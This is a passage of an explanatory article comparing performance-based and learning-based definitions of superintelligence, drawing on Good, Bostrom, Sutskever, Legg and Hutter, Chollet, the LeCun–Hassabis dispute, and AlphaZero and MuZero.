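# Superintelligence as a general learner, and why today's AI agents depend on the domains they were trained in

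## What does it mean to define superintelligence by learning?

Superintelligence means an intelligence far above that of the most capable humans, and the word nearly always refers to a hypothetical machine. Most definitions are based on performance, so a superintelligent machine would have to outperform the best people at science, business, persuasion and almost every other kind of mental work. A less common definition is based on learning. A system that meets it may know almost nothing about medicine or contract law at first, as long as it could master either quickly and from little experience.

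For decades, writers on superintelligence had little reason to choose between the two definitions, because no machine came close to meeting either. AI systems are now highly skilled in many subjects, but researchers disagree about how much of that skill reflects an ability to learn and how much comes from training that had already covered the same material. The disagreement is hard to understand without knowing something about how these systems acquire their skills.

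### How present AI systems learn

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives the standard account of how today's leading AI systems learn. These systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, represented by a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes, so that its output improves. After an enormous number of these small adjustments, whatever the model has learned about French verbs or tax law is stored in the weights.

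The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, a language model's only task is to predict the next word. Knowledge of the subject helps with this, just as knowing some chemistry helps a person guess the next word of a chemistry paper. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this is why a model trained on such a narrow task can do so many other things.

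Reinforcement learning comes later and works by trial and error. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, described it in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his description, developers give the model a problem, and the model takes thousands of steps, perhaps hundreds of thousands, to reach a solution. The solution gets a single grade, which is the training signal for every step, so steps that led to a good result become more likely in future. Sometimes a program can compute the grade, for example by checking a proof or running tests on a piece of code. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and developers use it above all for mathematics and programming.

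Sutskever points out a difference between the stages that will matter a good deal. Pretraining takes in all the data there is, so nobody has to decide subject by subject what the model should study. With reinforcement learning somebody does have to decide, and companies keep whole teams busy building new practice tasks. (He suspects that those choices help to explain why models are so uneven.)

Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed, no matter how many conversations it has. Developers improve released models by training them further and releasing the updated versions.

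A model whose weights are fixed can still get better at a task during a session through in-context learning, in which the contents of the session so far shape what it produces next. For example, a model given the rules of an invented card game and ten sample hands will usually play better than it would have without them. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so a new session starts from the same place as the last one did unless someone has saved notes and gives them to the model. Continual learning is more demanding because it must continue after release and carry over from each task to the next, as an employee's learning does.

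An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and sees their results. A model only turns inputs into outputs, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that feeds the model observations, carries out the actions it picks and manages its memory. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the word "scaffolding" for this software. A coding agent, for instance, reads a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

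A domain is a family of tasks that share rules, materials and standards of success, such as chess or contract law. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on how fast or how well a learner picks up another. It can be positive, as when knowing Latin makes Italian easier to learn, or negative, as when a Londoner's habit of looking right first before crossing the road becomes dangerous in Paris. A system is domain-bound in a domain if its skill there depends on training that covered that domain or a closely related one. A coding agent that writes excellent Python because it has practised on millions of Python problems may be domain-bound and still extremely useful.

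### Definitions by performance

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later definitions descend from his. Good used it to argue that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

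Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, replaced Good's term with the one now in use. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. The definition leaves open what it is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom grants that these groups can do things no individual could, but argues that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

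Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent* quotes Good's definition as the origin of the concept and breaks the idea down by domain. In any one domain, a machine can be worse than most people, about equal to them, better most of the time, better by a wide margin, or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. A superintelligence is either better by a wide margin or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because in some domains, such as noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a competent human.

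*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives a more recent and more demanding definition. It distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks, from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. ASI would do better than that group, and perhaps ten times faster. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is not ASI because it does nothing else.

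The example includes a date because better tools make people more capable, which raises the standard a machine must exceed to be superhuman. If the experts had enough time and could use any technology, they could build an ASI to solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the experts to the tools available on that date.

These definitions are all based on what a system can do when it is assessed. An assessor compares its results with people's across a list of domains, regardless of how it acquired its skills. There are good reasons to focus on current ability. Employers care about it, and a government worried about dangerous capabilities has most reason to look at it, since a system that can already design a pathogen is dangerous however it learned to.

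### A mind that can learn every job

Sutskever starts by criticizing the term AGI. In his interview with Patel, he says the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI". A chess program could beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, so people said the field needed an AI that could do everything. Pretraining then seemed to deliver it, because more pretraining made a model better at everything more or less evenly. Sutskever thinks both ideas overshot. By that standard, he says, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

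Sutskever compares a finished superintelligence to a superintelligent 15-year-old, a great student who is very eager but does not know much yet. If told to become a programmer or a doctor, it would go and learn, and putting it to work would involve a period of trial and error on the job. When Patel summarized the proposal as "a mind which can learn to do every single job" rather than one that already knows how, Sutskever answered "Yes".

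The force of Sutskever's remark about human beings depends on the definition of AGI. Patel had mentioned OpenAI's, which he paraphrased as the ability to do every single job a human can do, and no person meets that definition. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, a standard that a person easily meets. Sutskever's point therefore works only against the first kind of definition, but it does show that we ordinarily call people intelligent without expecting them to start out knowing everything.

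The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier distinguished two ways in which an agent might come to do well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the agent for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, a very general technology that still requires engineers to design every appliance. His examples were the game-playing systems of the day, trained at enormous length on StarCraft, Dota or Go. In the generalisation-based approach, the agent can understand a new task with little or no training on it, because it generalises from experience of other tasks. His example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned only to predict the next word and then set records on several other language tasks without further training on them.

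Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful. He was most confident about driving, and thought the approach might also automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He expected it to struggle with a job like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the rivals, the staff, the politics and how all of these will change, which is far too much to simulate, and there have been too few chief executives for a system to learn the job by repetition. People can do the job, even though neither evolution nor childhood gave them any practice at it, because they reuse skills they acquired for other purposes.

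He also treated the distinction as a spectrum, and current models show why. They get broad pretraining, which is close to his generalisation-based approach, and then heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that developers picked, which is close to the task-based one. If such a model does well on a legal problem, for example, that result alone doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

Eric Drexler had drawn a similar distinction in a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he separated general learning from universal competence and complained that people had misunderstood what intelligence means. He thinks that AI developed task by task can reach superhuman performance across a range of complex work, which Ngo doubts. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research whom Musser interviewed, states the learning view most bluntly. He says a truly intelligent system would not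 need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a human being and would have "read far less than us", but would learn and reason much better. Related ideas, some more formal and some more ambitious, include François Chollet's measure of intelligence, the proposal to aim at "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI, and David Silver's "superlearner".

### Where the definitions come apart

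Imagine an economy with 1,000 jobs. System A does all of them better than any person from the first day, but it cannot learn anything new. System B can do none of them on its first day, but after a month it does them all as well as A.

On day one, A is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, at least if "practically every field" means the fields that exist, and B is not. By the learning definition, B is a superintelligence and A is not. After a month, both systems would pass any test on the 1,000 jobs, so no such test could tell them apart. If someone then invents a new job, B will learn it in a few weeks, but A will never be able to do it.

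How much this matters depends on how fast the list of jobs changes. If the list never changed, A would be the better choice, since it needs no month of apprenticeship and makes no beginner's mistakes on real patients or contracts. But A's advantage erodes if tools, laws and products change every year.

Defenders of the performance definitions can reasonably reply that learning an unfamiliar trade is itself an intellectual activity, one that people do quite well and A cannot do at all. So A does not surpass people in all intellectual activities, and it fails Good's definition. It probably fails Bostrom's too, because his list includes scientific creativity, and it is hard to see how a system that cannot learn could do original science for long.

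The reply is correct but incomplete. A definition by performance already requires learning if the list of domains is open-ended and includes domains nobody has thought of yet, but not if the list is closed. Every test anyone can actually run has a closed list. A benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule) contains only the problems its makers thought of, and developers who know what kind of problems those are can train for them, so a system like A could come to look like a system like B.

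The example also leaves open who does the learning. Suppose the company that makes A notices job 1,001, collects some examples and trains a new version of A that can do it. The company, with its training procedure, has learned the job, but the model learned nothing while it was in use. Genewein and colleagues make the technical version of this point about AIXI, an idealised agent that represents the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network design together with the algorithm that trains it, scored on its results over a whole lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with an already trained model, one must first give AIXI the same training data.

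B would become A if somebody froze its weights at the end of the month. Today's AI therefore looks more like B if we count the whole laboratory, including its engineers and its next training run, and more like A if we count only the released model and what it can learn within a session. Two people who disagree about whether today's AI is a "general learner" may be judging different systems.

If B worked as Patel imagines, it would soon meet both definitions. Copies of it could do different jobs throughout the economy at the same time and then merge what they had learned, which human workers cannot do with their minds. The resulting model could do every job, making it a superintelligence by performance, without ever having improved its own software. Sutskever agreed that such a quick learner could bring very rapid economic growth, but he would not say how rapid, because the world is large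 and different parts of it move at different speeds.

### Breadth, speed and final level

A general learner here means a system that can reach high skill in many domains it was not prepared for, using little experience in each. This definition combines three criteria: how many domains the system can learn, how quickly it learns them, and how skilled it becomes. System B is an easy case because it is outstanding on all three, but a real system could meet one and fail the others.

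Breadth is easy to confuse with strength, but Musser explains that an intelligence's level and its generality are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write coherent sentences. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, based only on the breadth of the language models of the time, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Breadth also depends on how one divides domains. A program that learns fifty board games can be said to have mastered fifty domains or one. Ngo noticed the same difficulty with AlphaZero, whose training against itself and later games against humans can be counted as one task or two.

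Speed here means sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A program that plays a thousand years' worth of simulated games over a weekend is fast in clock time but very sample-inefficient, and its method fails where experience is scarce and can't be simulated. Sutskever's favourite comparison is the teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice, but that teenager has already spent sixteen years looking at roads and moving objects. A fair measure of speed has to account for what the learner knew or could do before the first lesson.

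Learners also differ in the level their skill reaches once further practice stops helping. Suppose one learner scores 80 out of 100 in a domain after ten hours but never gets past 85, while another needs 1,000 hours to reach 80 and ends at 99. The first is more useful for work that changes every few months, and the second for a single hard problem that will stay the same for years. Present systems can reach a remarkably high level in some domains. Genewein and colleagues cite a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These results don't show how much practice in mathematics and programming came first, or how well the same systems would do in a trade they had never met.

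Defining superintelligence by learning also leaves out a threshold, which Bostrom's definition supplies by comparing a system with the best human brains. An ordinary person already learns broadly and fairly quickly and reaches a human level, so a superintelligent learner has to be better in at least one of these respects. Sutskever does not specify whether his 15-year-old would need less experience than people do, reach a higher final level, or both. Patel's scenario of pooled learning would work even if the system learned no faster than a person, because the advantage comes from having many copies.

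Today's agents therefore need a different kind of test for each claim. A test of breadth needs results from largely unrelated domains that training did not target. A test of speed needs an environment no model has seen before and a count of the actions the agent takes to master it, preferably alongside the count for a person starting fresh. To test the final level, experts should judge the agent's finished work on long, real assignments by the standard they would apply to a colleague.

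## Can general learning ability be defined precisely?

A general learner reaches high skill in many domains from little experience, but "high", "many" and "little" are all vague. Several researchers have tried to define them mathematically. The two best-known attempts differ on whether a system should get credit for what it knew from the start.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized experts' definitions of human intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

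In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Nobody explains the goal to the agent, so it has to learn from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

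An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided their total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment over the whole interaction. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself will do.)

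Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments.

The environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

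Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores poorly on this measure. It earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in other environments. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions tend to bring reward would score higher, because it can exploit at least a few regularities in a huge number of environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running all the shorter candidates, but some never stop, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can keep getting closer to the true value but never finish. A practical test would have to sample environments and use a substitute for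 K. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that a definition doesn't also have to serve as a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though no finite set of checks can rule out every pattern.

The weights are a more serious problem. K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents but concede that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. This objection has some merit, because a game in which the same button always wins has a much larger weight than chess or medicine,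 and it isn't obvious why skill at it should matter more.

Universal intelligence measures achievement over all these environments, and learning speed affects the score only through the reward it brings. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent scores higher in a given environment depends on whether that environment's rewards come mostly early or late.

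The formula also doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter say of an agent that works from an absurdly large table of ready-made answers that they "simply do not care" how it succeeds, as long as it succeeds widely. Universal intelligence is therefore defined by performance, but over an open-ended list of tasks. An agent that could do 1,000 jobs and learn nothing else would score poorly, because 1,000 jobs are a tiny part of the sum.

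### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the complaint that developers can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, they can make a system good at any task they know about in advance, even if it is a very poor learner. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula amounts to

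$$\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

A system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. Whoever chooses the scope can use the value term to give some tasks more weight than others.

Skill is the level the system has to reach, which is a fixed threshold in one version of the formula and the highest level the system can attain in the other. Training can go differently each time, so the full formula also includes the probability of each possible course of training. A system that succeeds in only some of them gets proportionately less credit.

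Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that is missing from the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Suppose the training data consist of two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The rule "anything above zero is true" fits both. If the test then includes −0.1 with the label "true", the rule fails, while a program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. If the simplest training rule still works in the test, the difficulty is zero and success adds nothing to the score. Chollet's final formula also takes account of what the developers built in, so a system that starts out with the solution scores zero too. This includes the giant table of answers, which could do very well by Legg and Hutter's definition.

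Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before its first lesson. Irrelevant knowledge barely counts, so a chess learner is barely penalized for knowing the names of birds. Experience is the new, relevant information the system receives during training, not the number of hours it trains. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten lessons of a 100-lesson course, only those ten count against it, while all 100 count against a slow learner that needs them all.

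Chollet also separates a learner from what it produces, and attributes intelligence to the learner and skill to the product. When developers train a neural network on one game, the learner is the training algorithm and the product is the finished network. One could also treat a released language model as the learner and any strategy it works out during a session as the product. Everything the model learned in pretraining would then count as part of its priors.

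### Ten hours or ten thousand

Suppose two agents both reach a 90% success rate in a new game. One needs 10 hours of play and the other needs 10,000, so call them Fast and Slow. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure priors and experience in hours of relevant practice, set the game's value to 1 and its generalisation difficulty to 0.5. (Chollet's own units are amounts of information, so real figures would look different.)

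If each agent starts with priors worth 10 hours, Fast scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 20, or 0.0225. Slow scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.000045, so Fast is about 500 times as efficient.

Now suppose Fast's developers had already trained it on hundreds of similar games, which gave it priors worth 20,000 hours. Its denominator rises to 20,010 and its score drops to half of Slow's. The game is also less new to Fast than to Slow, so its generalisation difficulty should be lower for Fast, say 0.05.

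| Assumption | Fast | Slow | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have priors worth 10 hours | 0.0225 | 0.000045 | Fast, 500 times |
| Fast has priors worth 20,000 hours | 0.0000225 | 0.000045 | Slow, 2 times |
| The game is also less new to Fast | 0.00000225 | 0.000045 | Slow, 20 times |

Each agent plays the same way in every row. Someone who watched both agents learn the game but didn't know their history would pick Fast every time.

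For many purposes that would be the right choice. An employer who needs the game played well by next week should hire Fast, wherever its head start came from. A researcher deciding which learning method to develop further should prefer Slow's if the last row is correct, because Fast's advantage may disappear in a game that resembles nothing in its training. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

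Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, since he defines difficulty, priors and experience in terms of the same kind of complexity. In practice, he advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that both can learn, and counting how much experience each needs to reach the same level. He also built ARC, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles with about three worked examples each. The evaluation puzzles are supposed to be new to both the system and its developers. Chollet admits that ARC does not measure generalisation difficulty, which is part of his formula. He thought a better format would let the test-taker keep trying and would count how much feedback it needed, an idea close to the later ARC-AGI-3.

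### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both definitions assume that one learner can be better than another across a wide range of problems. Some critics think a theorem published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997 rules this out. The theorem concerns a finite set of options and a finite set of scores, and treats each possible way of assigning scores to options as one problem. If all these problems get equal weight, any two search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average after any given number of tries.

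For example, each of three closed boxes may be empty or hold a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. Ann and Ben both open box 1 first. If it is empty, Ann opens box 2 and Ben opens box 3. Each finds a coin in six of the eight arrangements. No other plan for opening at most two boxes does better, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others.

Now suppose that boxes 1 and 3 always match. Only four arrangements remain. Ann finds a coin in three of them, but Ben finds one in only two, because whenever box 1 is empty, he next opens box 3, which must be empty too. Ann's method is better in this world, but Ben's would be better if boxes 1 and 2 always matched instead.

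The theorem therefore doesn't apply once some problems are more likely than others. Legg and Hutter give this reply to critics who cite the theorem against their formula, which gives simpler environments more weight. They acknowledged that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but they knew of none. Chollet concludes from the theorem that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. A general learner needs assumptions that hold in many domains, for example that objects persist or that similar causes have similar effects. It will do badly in worlds where those assumptions are false, but this matters little if they are true in the world we live in.

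### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, draw a much stronger conclusion from the theorem. They argue that true generality is infeasible, that humans don't have it, and that AI research should aim at something else.

They argue that evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to survival. People are excellent at those tasks and at learning similar ones, and they mistake this for generality because they can't see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but the authors consider him good only by human standards, because programs that are not particularly hard to write can beat him easily.

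Chollet also thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, and has better evidence for it. People can find a nearly optimal shortest route through a small set of points on a map almost without effort. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. They are also good at packing shapes in two dimensions, but much worse in three, and they cannot do it in four. These problems all have plenty of structure, so the poor results reflect limits in people's abilities.

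Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to *do* tasks or only be able to *learn* them. The second is whether the tasks that count are all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. If we apply the first axis to superintelligence, Good's and Bostrom's definitions fall on the "do" side, and Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old falls on the "learn" side.

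They also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that the popular ones all fail. Universal intelligence is infeasible, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Chollet's definition is inconsistent, because he calls human intelligence general but only "in a limited sense". OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, can't be assessed, because the list of tasks to check keeps growing.

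The feasibility argument is weak. Universal intelligence is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The formula also doesn't require equal effort on every task, since the weights shrink so quickly. The energy argument assumes that each task needs its own share, but a learner that understands arithmetic can use it in bookkeeping, carpentry and chemistry without spending more energy to relearn it. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How often each happens is an empirical question, and the answer can't be derived from the no-free-lunch theorem.

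One proposal replaces the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks beyond human abilities. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. The proposal's slogan is that protein folding and laundry folding should be jobs for two different AIs.

The slogan and the definition are in some tension, because a system that can adapt to any human task sounds very general. Chollet's distinction between a learner and what it produces resolves most of this tension, because a single general learner could produce a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, each better at its job than one network that tried to do both. The authors leave open whether the learner itself would be one architecture or several, though they suspect that fast adaptation needs a variety of models.

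SAI also has weaknesses. Its proponents don't define which tasks are useful. They say that speed of adaptation gives them a clear metric, whereas tests of skill need an endless list of benchmarks. But speed also has to be measured on particular tasks, and developers can train for those too. Most importantly, the metric doesn't account for what a system already knew. Judged by speed alone, Fast beats Slow in every row of the table, even where Fast had practised on hundreds of similar games.

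### Are human beings general learners?

LeCun had already provoked a public argument on this subject in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only have the illusion of being general. He said "we suck" at chess because we lack the memory to search through enough moves. He had made the point more mildly in an earlier talk in Paris, calling AGI "kind of a misnomer", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

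Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models come close. He was appealing to the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent it, along with science and the 747. Elon Musk took his side, though Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* quotes only the words "Demis is right".

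Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't consider obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The Turing machine argument is the weaker side of this exchange. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns. Being able to run any program is very different from being able to find the right one from a few hours' experience, and the dispute is about the second ability. The condition "given enough time, memory and data" ignores how efficiently a system learns, which both Chollet's measure and SAI are meant to capture.

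The argument that people are specialised because they can learn only a tiny sliver of possible problems is also weak. There are about a million combinations of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and about two to the power of a million rules that assign a yes or no to each combination. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to know an answer is to look it up. No learner, however intelligent, could predict the answers it hadn't seen. If failing on such problems makes people specialised, then every possible mind is specialised, and the word can't be used to distinguish one mind from another.

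Much of the disagreement is therefore about wording. Both sides agree that finite systems must specialise and that people can learn many things evolution never prepared them for. LeCun calls human intelligence "specialised" because of what it lacks, while Hassabis calls it "general" because of how much people have achieved. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rule that when a scientist replaces a vague everyday word with an exact one, the new definition is not true or false, only more or less satisfactory for its purpose. Chollet says much the same about his own formula.

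LeCun and Hassabis even seem to agree on defining intelligence by learning rather than doing. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun said in 2026 that real intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not accumulated knowledge or skills. Hassabis's best examples, chess and the 747, are also things people had to work out for themselves.

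The remaining disagreement is empirical. It is about how many useful domains a single learner can master with realistic resources, and whether adding a domain makes the others easier or harder to learn. Chollet's terms are the most helpful for investigating these questions, even though nobody can compute his formula. Anyone who calls an agent a general learner should be able to state its range of tasks, level of skill, amount of experience and priors.

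The priors are the hardest of the four to specify. Chollet wanted every test to list the knowledge it assumes. That is manageable for a puzzle made of coloured squares, but far harder when testing a language model trained on billions of pages, because nobody knows how much of a "new" game those pages already contained.

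## Does a general learner have to start from nothing?

Requiring a general learner to start from scratch could mean that it must be new to the domain or that it must be a blank slate. Someone might impose this requirement because a "new" game may resemble thousands of pages that a language model has already read. A 40-year-old who picks up a cello for the first time is new to the domain, but she can already count, recognise a tune, control her hands and understand her teacher. A neural network with random weights is a blank slate because it has not learned anything yet.

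A general learner has to cope with domains that are new to it, but it may bring any amount of knowledge from elsewhere. Chollet's formula would lower its score for any of that knowledge that proved relevant. Some researchers nevertheless think a blank slate is the best starting point for superintelligence, because a machine trained on human knowledge might inherit human limits. Their best evidence comes from games.

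### One algorithm, one network per game

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore 800 continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its predicted result closer to the actual one and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network better choices to learn from.

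AlphaZero's weights were random at first, so its early moves were close to random. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generating games and another 64 adjusting the network. In chess alone, AlphaZero played 44 million practice games, roughly 240 times the total of about 180,000 that a person would reach by playing ten games a day for fifty years.

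It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a longer match in which it won 155 games out of 1,000 against Stockfish and lost only six. It also won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo, a champion program, and 61% of its Go games against its own predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. (For that evaluation, the Go network trained for 13 days.)

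AlphaZero started with some knowledge of each game. Its developers gave it the exact rules, which its search needed to work out the position after each move. They also arranged its inputs in a grid to match the board, and used the typical number of legal moves in each game to set how much it experimented.

Two years after the first AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns its own model of the game instead of being given most of the rules. One part of the program turns the board or screen into an internal summary. Another predicts how an action would change that summary and what reward would follow. A third uses the summary to suggest moves and estimate how well things will turn out. MuZero then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences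 of moves. It still gets a list of the legal moves in the current position, but it has to learn what they lead to.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%. That took 20 billion frames of play per game, or more than ten years at normal speed. Another version used only 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and still reached a median of 731%.

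MuZero's results were very uneven. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, it scored about 35 times as much as the human tester. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past ladders, drops and an enemy to reach a key before earning any points. MuZero scored zero in that game, while the tester scored 4,753. A program that learns only from rewards has little to learn from until it earns one by chance.

AlphaZero's developers trained a new network for every game. The chess network could not have played shogi at all, because its inputs described an 8×8 board and shogi is played on a 9×9 board. The shogi network also began with random weights, so it learned no faster because of the chess training, whereas a human chess player would have had a head start.

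So a general algorithm can produce a series of agents that each know only one domain. Chollet's distinction between a learner and its product applies here. As a learner, AlphaZero was fairly general, at least among board games, but it needed enormous experience. Each agent it produced was as limited to its own game as Deep Blue was to chess. Silver and colleagues, who developed AlphaZero, wrote in 2018 that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed at "even slightly modified tasks".

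### A fixed network that adapts within minutes

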